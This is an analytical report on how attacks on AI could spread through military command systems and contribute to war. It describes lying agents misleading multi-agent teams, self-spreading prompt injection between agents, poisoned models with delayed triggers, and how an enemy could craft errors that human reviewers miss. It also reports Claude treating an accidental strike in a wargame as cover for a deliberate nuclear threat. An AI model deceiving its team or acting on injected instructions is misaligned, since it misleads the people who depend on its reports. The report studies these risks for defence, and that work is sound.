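AI agents are a closer match for the staff work that armed forces now give language models, because the agents pass each other written reports. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave groups of five agents 120 stories in which people moved an object from place to place. Each agent saw only some of the moves, and the group had to work out where the object ended up. All five agents in a group ran the same model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5.

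A majority of the agents found the right place in 72.5 per cent of runs when all five were honest, but when one lied, a majority of the other four did so in only 14.2 per cent. In about half of the failures, most agents settled on the liar's answer, and in the rest they reached no conclusion. The agents adopted the false report more readily than the matching true one, and they kept repeating it after the liar had left.

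In one of the lies, the agent took a true but outdated report of the object's position and claimed to have received it after the object last moved. A report of a launcher's position that morning could mislead a military staff in the same way if it were passed off as current.

The drop overstates the effect of the lie alone. The lying agent had always seen the final move, so the group also lost an accurate account of it. The researchers also set the models to reason only a little or not at all, and more careful reasoning might have exposed some of the lies. Still, Grok-4.5 did best when all agents were honest and worst when one lied, so an army cannot assume the model that cooperates best in ordinary tests will also be the hardest to mislead.

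Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in teams of agents and followed it through their messages. They counted the claim as having reached an agent if the agent's output repeated or relied on it. In their fitted model, the claim eventually reached every agent in teams with one central agent, and between 82 and 98 per cent of agents in the other three arrangements.

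Their model also explains why the claim spread so far. It adds a rate *δ* at which agents drop an error. If every agent listens to *k* others, and each of those has a probability *β* of passing the error on in each round, the number of agents holding the error grows at first when *kβ*/*δ* is greater than 1. If agents always drop the error after one round, *δ* is 1 and the formula is the same as *R* = *kq*. But the fitted value of *δ* was never above 0.025, so an agent typically kept repeating the error for 40 rounds or more. With four connections and a *δ* of 0.025, a 1 per cent chance of passing the error on in each round would give an *R* of 1.6. How long a system keeps repeating an error can therefore matter more than how easily it first accepts it.

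Xie and colleagues also found that once a team of agents had agreed on a false claim, the agreement was hard to reverse. They had more success when they intervened early with software that traced claims through the messages between agents. The software kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs.

Instructions can spread between agents, as false claims can. In several experiments, researchers have given an agent text that leads it to follow an instruction and pass it to other agents, making the text a self-spreading prompt injection. *Mind Viruses* (2026) estimates that such text will tend to spread exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of infecting each one. This is equivalent to *R* being above 1.

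*AgentWorm* (2026) reports success rates of 40 to 84 per cent, depending on the model. It multiplies these by an assumed five contacts per agent to get an *R* of 2.0 to 4.2. With only one contact per agent, *R* could not exceed 1 at any success rate.

The speed of spread may depend more on how an organisation schedules its agents than on which model they use. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, agents typically infected others ten time steps after being infected themselves, whichever model they used, mainly because of how often the schedule gave them a turn. Military agents that exchange summaries once a day would spread an instruction over weeks, but the same agents could spread it within an hour if they worked continuously.

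In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, an agent's bad behaviour comes from the text it is working with, and its parameters do not change. This makes the agent easier to fix than a poisoned model, because operators can reset it and use the same model again. But they also have to find every shared file and stored summary that contains the text, or the agent may read it again.

Communication can also help agents correct each other. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) says that interaction can have two opposing effects, and warns against treating agreement between agents as evidence that they are right. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, communication helped the honest groups, none of which had a majority for the right answer before their agents exchanged information. Adding observers with no first-hand evidence reduced agreement on the wrong answer but did not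 help the groups find the right one. An army that adds reviewing agents with no new source of information should likewise expect fewer confident mistakes but no better knowledge of where the launcher is.

### Slow and separate networks

Many military systems cannot pass errors on so easily. Military networks are often slow, separated by level of secrecy, and incompatible with one another, so a staff officer may have to read a position from one screen and type it into another. Each such gap lowers *k*, and the officer may catch an obvious error, such as a ground unit's position in a lake.

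The CrowdStrike update did little harm to US forces, but this is weak evidence that separating systems stops an error from spreading. General Charles Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on the day of the outage that reports showed no impact on operations. The Defense Health Agency said it was unaffected because it did not use the software, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD ‘monitoring’ networks in wake of CrowdStrike outage*. CrowdStrike does have Pentagon customers, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Chiefs Chairman says DoD operations not affected by widespread CrowdStrike ‘glitch’* (2024), but neither report shows how many military computers received the update.

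The United States is trying to remove many of these gaps. Its Joint All-Domain Command and Control plan aims to link sensors, analysis and action across all the armed services, and an extended version includes allies. AI is central to the analysis stage. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, recommended a framework to guide the plan's investments and measure its progress. Without such a framework, outsiders cannot easily tell how many connections already exist. Maven's growth to over 100,000 users suggests that at least one shared system now reaches a large part of the force.

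Poor connections can also make an error last longer. If someone moves a false track from one network to another on a slide or a memory stick, someone has to move the correction the same way, and people tend to copy alarming news sooner than they copy its correction. Slow links also give staff more time to notice a mistake before it reaches a weapon. The argument that poor connections limit the spread of errors is therefore convincing for a cascade that takes minutes, but less so for a false report that circulates for weeks.

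### Planting false tracks in an exercise

An exercise could measure *k* and *q* directly. The organisers would plant harmless false tracks, each with a hidden tag, and record which systems received each one, which used it in their own output and how long each step took. In the simple model, following the error onward from about 100 affected systems would be enough to tell an *R* of 0.8 from an *R* of 1.2. The organisers would need to follow more systems if a few did most of the spreading.

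Testers should plant true tracks as well as false ones, because otherwise a network that rejected everything would get a perfect score. For each false track, they should compare the number of sources shown on the approving officer's screen with the actual number. They should also send out a correction and count how many of the affected systems it reached, including training datasets and document stores. Some runs should have wartime deadlines and jammed links, since the network could look safer than it is when people have more time and the links work.

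If most false tracks died out after two or three systems even under wartime conditions, and corrections caught up with the rest, Lohn's hope that designers can contain failures would look realistic. If false tracks regularly reached the target list before anyone could correct them, that would be good evidence for Eckersley and Scharre's concern about connected systems within one army. Spread between opposing armies would need a separate test. The organisers would have to repeat the exercise as the Pentagon connected more systems, because each new link could raise *R*.

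## Do people and organisations catch the error in time?

People have caught dangerous machine errors within minutes when they could check a second source the fault had not affected. They have done worse when they had no such source or already expected an attack. The best-known cases are decades old, and none was an attack on AI. Experimenters have since tested how people respond to wrong AI advice, but they chose the errors at random, whereas an enemy would choose errors that people are likely to miss.

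### The case for trusting organisations

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They spent time on US aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land jets on a crowded deck. La Porte also studied air traffic control. The researchers called these "high-reliability organisations" and looked for what such organisations did differently.

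In routine work, aircraft carrier crews follow rank. When the pace rises, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing if the deck is not clear. Several people watch or listen to the same operation, so one can catch another's mistake. Crews also reward people who report their own errors. A sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* once reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the sailor the next day.

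High-reliability theory does not assume people are perfectly rational. Scott Sagan, one of its critics, summarises its view as "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties" (quoted in a 2019 blog essay, *High reliability organizations*). In the invented targeting chain, a reliable organisation would let the officer halt a strike over a small doubt, and her commander would thank her even if the target turned out to be real.

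Armies also have a selfish reason to catch errors, because a weapon that hits the wrong target wastes ammunition and may kill their own soldiers. But this incentive works best for failures they can see. An army that shoots down a friendly aircraft will find out within hours, but it may never learn that it has destroyed a milk lorry behind enemy lines.

Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the theory on US nuclear forces, which had strong reason to be reliable, in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. His publisher, Princeton University Press, says he found a hidden history of "close calls" in formerly classified archives. In an abstract also titled *Limits of safety*, Sagan partly blames extra safety devices and tight coupling, as normal accident theory does. He adds that the interests of an organisation's members limit how much it learns from near-accidents.

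Dulac and colleagues also doubt that the high-reliability findings are much use for complex, high-risk systems. War adds a further problem because an enemy may use a deception only once, after studying how the other side checks for it, whereas a carrier crew learns from thousands of similar landings.

### False attacks on the screens, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike, with over 200 missiles launched from submarines. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The attack was a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning system.

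*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memorandum, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of what happened next. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. The warning satellites and radars, which were working normally and sent some of their data straight to these command centres, showed no missiles. Officers concluded in under six minutes that the warning was false. According to an Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, NORAD gave the all-clear eight minutes after the test data appeared.

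Even so, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Brown still found the episode reassuring. He told President Carter that the system was designed to let human judgement override computer mistakes, and that a new rule about connecting the test computer had eliminated the chance of a repeat. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that after months of tests his staff could not reproduce the exact failure or say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

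A different fault caused new false alarms within seven months. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages with zeros where the numbers of attacking missiles would go. A faulty chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the false alert of 3 June. At about 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Its officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but Strategic Air Command still told bomber crews to start their engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) puts that order less than two minutes after the first false display. Ten minutes later, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles.

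Officers had three reasons to reject the data: no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the displays at different command posts did not match. But the emergency procedure was still running after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. On 6 June the fault recurred when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to look for it. A software change meant to catch the error did not work, and bomber crews started their engines again.

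Forden points out that the 1980 numbers looked random, while the 1979 display showed a realistic attack. The 1979 alarm is therefore closer to deception, since someone had designed the false data to look real. Officers still rejected it within minutes because the sensor data reached them by a separate path. An enemy who could corrupt that path too would have left them with much less evidence for judging the alarm.

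Sagan was less impressed than Brown by these "human safeguards", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). He argued that if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, officers might have been more nervous and might have launched bombers or worse. He also criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of how they had designed the system. The record supports Brown's view that people recognised the errors quickly, but also Sagan's view that the organisation was poor at preventing new ones.

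### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. It rated the alert's reliability as "highest". According to BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), a separate group of operators told the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, that they had registered no missiles, but his instructions were to rely on the computer. He reported a malfunction anyway. He knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

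Petrov expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also found the alert suspiciously strong, because it had supposedly passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. Even so, he later put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50. In *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) think the satellite probably saw sunlight reflected from high clouds, which can look like the hot gases from a missile's engine.

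Petrov made the right judgement under great pressure and against his instructions. But he probably did not prevent a nuclear war on his own, though popular accounts often say he did. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces were expected to wait for actual nuclear explosions before firing back.

Petrov's account suggests that catching the error depended on who was on shift, which is not a very reliable check. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues would have raised the alarm. The army later reprimanded him for mistakes in his logbook, and he believed that investigators wanted to blame him for faults in a system that had been rushed into service. This fits Sagan's argument that an organisation's members may have reasons not to learn from its failures.

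### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot

People can also introduce errors that the machine did not make. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. The plane was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misread data from the ship's Aegis combat system and concluded that it was a fighter descending towards them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. About seven minutes after take-off, the crew shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

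The correct information was on the ship's screens, and at least one other US ship nearby interpreted it correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*. The crew had a reliable machine, but they were in a battle and expected an attack. The mistake also reached Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who first told the public that the plane had been diving at over 500 miles per hour. Investigators found that it had been climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

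Crews of the Patriot air-defence system had the opposite problem in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they accepted its wrong output. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

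A British inquiry found that the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their training had also focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. On 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

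Ordinary faults, clouds and human mistakes caused these failures, and none of the systems used the kind of learned model that armed forces are now adopting. The cases help show how people treat a machine's output under pressure, but they cannot show how often people would catch an enemy's attack on AI.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias can make people act on a wrong alert, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested the first kind of error on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They could then keep or change their answer after seeing an adviser's recommendation. The experimenters described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested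 or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those with almost none tended to distrust it, and those with the most were better at judging when to follow it.

In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the answer from the picture.

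| Result with an AI adviser | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice, as a share of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change their answer when the advice was right, as a share of all rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

For an army worried about attacks, 8.3 per cent is a more useful figure than 3.9, because the lower figure also counts rounds in which the AI was right. The 8.3 per cent rate is still less than half the public's. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice compared with the public's 52 per cent, but the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers suggest that military training helped, but could not show that it was the cause. The public took the test three years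 before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the table's last result as a reluctance to accept good advice. However, it is weak evidence of distrust, because their totals suggest that they also counted cadets who had already given the AI's answer and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds had an AI adviser, so about 520 easy rounds had one. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly all of these, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet.

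Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. Trusting a tested system is usually sensible, but it would not protect them from a backdoor that the tests had missed. A good record can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An enemy could exploit this by letting a poisoned model work well for months before using the trigger.

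The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A targeting program that required one click to approve a strike but a written explanation to reject it would also discourage people from correcting errors, with much higher stakes.

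The aircraft experiment could not test the second kind of automation bias, in which people overlook something because the machine gives no alert. A printed pattern that hides a launcher from the machine would cause this kind of error, because the approving officer would have no entry to reject.

### Why an enemy's errors are harder to catch

Suppose reviewers catch 80 out of 100 random errors because most of the errors look odd, such as a tank in the middle of a lake. An enemy who knows what the reviewers look for will cause errors like the 20 they missed. The same reviewers might then catch almost none of the enemy's errors, even though they caught 80 per cent in tests with random errors.

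An enemy who knew how officers had recognised past false alarms could design a more convincing one. Petrov doubted the alert partly because it showed only five missiles, so an enemy faking an attack would show hundreds. In June 1980 officers noticed that command posts had different numbers, so a careful enemy would send every post the same ones. This would be much harder than causing a random fault, though, because the enemy would have to reach several systems and keep the false data consistent across them.

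The enemy may also have corrupted all the evidence a reviewer sees. In the earlier false-track example, the officer could study the target-list entry for an hour without learning that most of its sources repeat one signal. Watching the original drone video might help, since a person may recognise a milk lorry that the detector did not, but phoning someone who knows the road might help more.

Even the officer's background knowledge may not be independent of the model's. Hershkovitz warns that analysts and AI systems often learn from the same public sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific publications. If an enemy has corrupted those sources, an analyst may agree with the model because both learned the same falsehood.

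An enemy can also choose when to send false data. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data during a battle, and an enemy would try to deceive people at a similar time. If the staff already expect a launcher on the road, they will need less evidence to believe a false report of one.

### When people stop trusting a sound system

An enemy may benefit just by making an army suspect its own AI, without corrupting anything. It could claim to have poisoned a model, or leave signs of tampering for investigators to find. Hershkovitz warns that suspicion alone can slow commanders down, so this kind of attack could work with little effort, although he does not measure the size of the effect.

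Whether the army should stop using the model depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose a sound detector finds 90 of 100 launchers, a poisoned one finds 20, and people without a detector find 40. If the chance of poisoning is *p*, the detector finds

90 − 70*p*

launchers on average. The army should keep using it unless *p* is above about 71 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of poisoning, the detector would still find 83 on average, more than twice as many as people alone. But these invented figures count only missed launchers. If a poisoned detector could also direct fire at a hospital, a much smaller suspicion would justify turning it off or limiting it to suggesting where to look.

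Armies may find it increasingly hard to go back to working without AI. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had used over two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. If commanders lost confidence in Maven, those twenty people could not do the old cell's work by hand. The US military effectively took the Patriot offline in 2003 in response to real failures, and it could do so because Iraq posed little threat from the air. An army under heavy missile attack might not be able to take its air defences offline.

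Repeated false alarms can also make people ignore a real one. In June 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent this. From January 1979 to June 1980, US officers held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America, none of which turned out to be an attack. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the staff could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. An enemy could try to create that situation by causing a series of obvious errors before the one that matters.

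### What makes human review work

To catch an error in time, people most need evidence that the attack has not touched. After the 1980 false alarms, NORAD added a display so that its staff could see what it was sending to the other command posts, which they could not do before. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's reports with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. In a targeting chain, the equivalent would be to show the approving officer the original images and at least one source that did not pass through the same software.

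People also need enough time to use that evidence. They can gain time by starting with steps that are easy to reverse. Starting the bombers' engines in 1980 protected them in case the attack was real but did not commit anyone to firing. An army could similarly send a second drone towards a suspected launcher while the officer checks the first report. The Patriot crew had a harder choice, because they believed a missile was heading for them and had only a minute. Designers of a defence that has to react that quickly cannot count on a person to catch a plausible error.

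Training should include believable false outputs, because obvious ones teach people to catch only obvious errors. Hershkovitz recommends war games in which AI output is plausible but unreliable. Like the PLA's training in overruling AI, these exercises also need correct outputs, including some that look strange, since the crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to trust their computer's output.

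Finally, reviewers need real authority to refuse. Hart and Goldwater advised separating the job of deciding whether an attack is under way from that of responding to it, so that people preparing to act do not also judge the evidence. Standing orders can undermine this authority. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from the organisation and not from automation bias. Incentives can also undermine it. An officer who expects blame for letting a launcher escape, but none for destroying a lorry, will probably approve the strike when she is unsure.

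## Could an exploited failure start or widen a war?

An exploited failure could start or widen a war, but only if several other things also went wrong, and people would have chances to stop it. No war is publicly known to have started this way. An attack on AI is more likely to contribute to nuclear war by corrupting the intelligence that leaders read than by taking over the decision to launch, which most nuclear-armed states say they will leave to people. Language models often escalate in simulated crises, but the results depend so much on how researchers design the simulation that they are weak evidence of how governments would act.

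### Four paths and where they can stop

| Path | Steps that must all happen | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| A false warning taken as an attack | False data enter a warning system; staff find nothing in time to contradict them; leaders believe the warning; they respond with force before the truth comes out | At a sensor the enemy has not reached, or with a leader who decides to wait |
| An accidental strike taken as intended | A manipulated system leads one side to hit the other; the victim works out who fired; its leaders think the strike was deliberate; they retaliate harder than the first side will accept | With a quick admission backed by evidence, or with a limited reply |
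| Automated forces reacting to each other | Both sides let machines respond without approval; a manipulated system does something that looks hostile; each response sets off another; the exchange does serious harm before people halt it | At any weapon that needs a person's approval, or when one side's machines hold back |
| A planted backdoor discovered in a crisis | One side plants a backdoor; the other finds it during a crisis; its leaders blame a rival and expect an attack; they strike while their own weapons still work | With a private protest, a backup system, or doubt about how old the backdoor is |

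If each of the four steps in a path had an independent 20 per cent chance of happening, the whole sequence would happen about once in 625 attempts. But a crisis makes every step more likely at once, because staff expect an attack, leaders trust the rival less and everyone has less time. If a crisis raised each chance to 50 per cent, the sequence would happen about once in 16 attempts. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why years of harmless errors in peacetime are poor evidence of safety in a crisis. Officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 as false before anyone fired, but no enemy had planned them.

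After an accidental strike, the side that fired has to persuade the victim that it was a mistake. A government that struck deliberately might also claim that someone tampered with its AI, so the victim will want proof. Providing it could mean showing a rival how the targeting system works and how to fool it, which many governments would refuse to do during a crisis.

A mistaken strike may change less if the two sides are already at war. On 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) cites it as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. A similar mistake across a tense border could give a government a reason to start a war, and a mistaken strike on a neutral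 country could bring that country into an existing war.

Automated forces could escalate quickly. Suppose each side's machines answer with 1.5 times the force they met. After ten responses, the force is about 58 times its starting level, and if each response takes 30 seconds, people have had only five minutes to notice. But if one side's machines answer with half the force they met while the other's still use 1.5 times, each pair of responses multiplies the force by 0.75 and the exchange dies out. One side can therefore stop the escalation alone, although its restraint would hurt it if the attack were real.

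A backdoor discovered in peacetime would probably cause a diplomatic row. In a crisis, the same backdoor could look like the first move of an attack, even if the rival had planted it years earlier as a precaution. The victim would not know how many other systems were affected, so its leaders might want to strike before their weapons failed. They might equally avoid a fight because they no longer trusted those weapons, much as Geist hopes uncertainty will deter a first strike. Their choice probably depends on whether they think the rival will attack anyway.

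### Nuclear warning and the decision to launch

US nuclear command, control and communications includes more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems by some estimates, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025). Some detect attacks, while others carry orders or check that orders are genuine. They all support the decision whether to use nuclear weapons, which belongs to the president.

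Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). These pledges leave room for AI in warning and analysis. Chris McGuire, speaking in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, called it "profoundly wrong" to want no AI anywhere in nuclear command and control. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning and would exclude it only from the decision to use the weapons.

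David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in IEEE Spectrum why leaving the decision to a human is not enough protection. People cannot process all the data from the world's sensors, so AI has to select and interpret much of it before a person sees anything. An enemy who manipulates that analysis can mislead a leader without touching the launch system. Danks adds that software on the sensor itself may discard the original image, so nobody can check it later.

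How seriously leaders should take a missile alarm depends on how likely they already thought an attack was. Suppose, for illustration, that an alarm is 100 times as likely during a real attack as at another time. If leaders had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000, the alarm should raise it to about 1 per cent. If intelligence reports had already convinced them that the chance was 1 in 10, the same alarm should raise it to about 92 per cent. An enemy, or an honest error, could therefore make a false alarm far more dangerous by corrupting the reports leaders read in the preceding week, even if the warning sensors were secure.

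AI could also reduce false alarms. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to remove false missile tracks, based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or recognise a faulty sensor from its odd readings. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists more decision time for leaders as a possible benefit, but it also lists less decision time and enemy action against AI as risks.

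A filter that removes false tracks could remove a real one if an enemy manipulated it. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. That could help analysts, but it would also remove a safeguard if every source passed through the same model before anyone saw it. In 1979, officers recognised the false attack because some sensor data reached them by a separate path. The Pentagon's plan to link its forces' sensors and commanders also includes nuclear command and control, according to Fujimoto and Benz.

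Some warning systems accept more false alarms in return for speed. Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) reports that a redacted US instruction on missile warning sets out such a trade-off for regional forces. China is developing the ability to launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first nuclear strike lands. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* points out that this adds opportunities for escalation through false signals and misread data. A country that plans to retaliate only after a nuclear explosion has much more time to discover that a warning was false.

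### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which language models played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, ran each combination ten times, and scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

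All five models escalated early on, even in a neutral situation with no initial attack, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. In some runs, the escalation score rose by more than half in one turn. Nuclear strikes were rare among models with safety training. They made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral situation, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without that training launched them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

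Simple changes can reduce the tendency to escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral situation with a small open model, whose average escalation score was 6.37. Making the model's output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent, to 3.33. Asking the model to consider de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, to 2.76, with no nuclear strikes. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but they tested only one model, and it still escalated somewhat.

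The de-escalation instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. If so few words can make a model less aggressive, an enemy might be able to use prompt injection to make it more aggressive, although Elbaum and Panter did not test this.

Newer models have behaved much more violently in one set of games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions available. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain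 the difference.

Payne's games also included accidental strikes. The program had a small chance of replacing a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and two of those were accidents in which GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. In its written reasoning in another game, Claude treated its own accident as useful cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. There were no matching games without accidents, so it is hard to tell how much the accidents changed the outcomes.

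Jensen and colleagues used single questions instead of long games. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios, cast real nuclear-armed states as the decision-maker and asked eight models each question five times. Depending on the model, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, but a strike in under 2 per cent. The rate for threats and strikes together averaged 31 per cent when models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised this rate by up to 8.3 percentage points, though the increase was statistically significant for only three models.

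The models also gave inconsistent answers. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks once could therefore get nuclear or non-nuclear advice from a model that nobody has tampered with, which would make manipulated advice hard to recognise.

### Why these are weak evidence about governments

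Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study, but in under 2 per cent of its crisis answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts whole games, each containing many decisions, while the second counts single answers. But the design of the test clearly matters a great deal too.

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that the games' objectives cause much of the escalation. They had models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models found ways out of the crisis even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and began to use nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times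 and, unlike Payne, let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they do not know which difference between the two designs mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, put more weight on training text. Public writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model learns from the public statements. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide data about models but very little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis.

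A model also has no real city at risk, and the simulations leave out most of the advisers, allies and generals who slow a real government down. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a game in which nuclear use is almost universal poorly matches the historical record. Payne notes that the record may be misleading, because it includes only crises that people survived.

The simulations are better evidence about the advice a model might give a government. But Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and all the models in these studies are now at least a generation old. Games that mix people and models come closer to real use. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), people on the NATO side faced a Russian team run by AI, and the organisers concluded that AI could put pressure on human decision-makers. A useful next step would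 be to plant false reports in such a game and compare teams with and without an AI adviser.

### Third parties and attribution

A third party might want two rivals to fight each other. It would only need to cause one serious mistake at a bad moment, which it could do without controlling either army. For example, it could corrupt one side's target data so that a patrol fires on the other side's ship. The ship's crew would be dead, and the side that fired would be the obvious suspect even though it had not intended the attack.

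This would still be difficult. The third party would need access to the right system and some knowledge of how both sides would react, and it would risk making enemies of both if they discovered the plot. A state close to one of the rivals might have better access than a small armed group. False data about a shared border or a busy strait might be easier to plant than a backdoor, because some data about such places comes from feeds that outsiders can write to.

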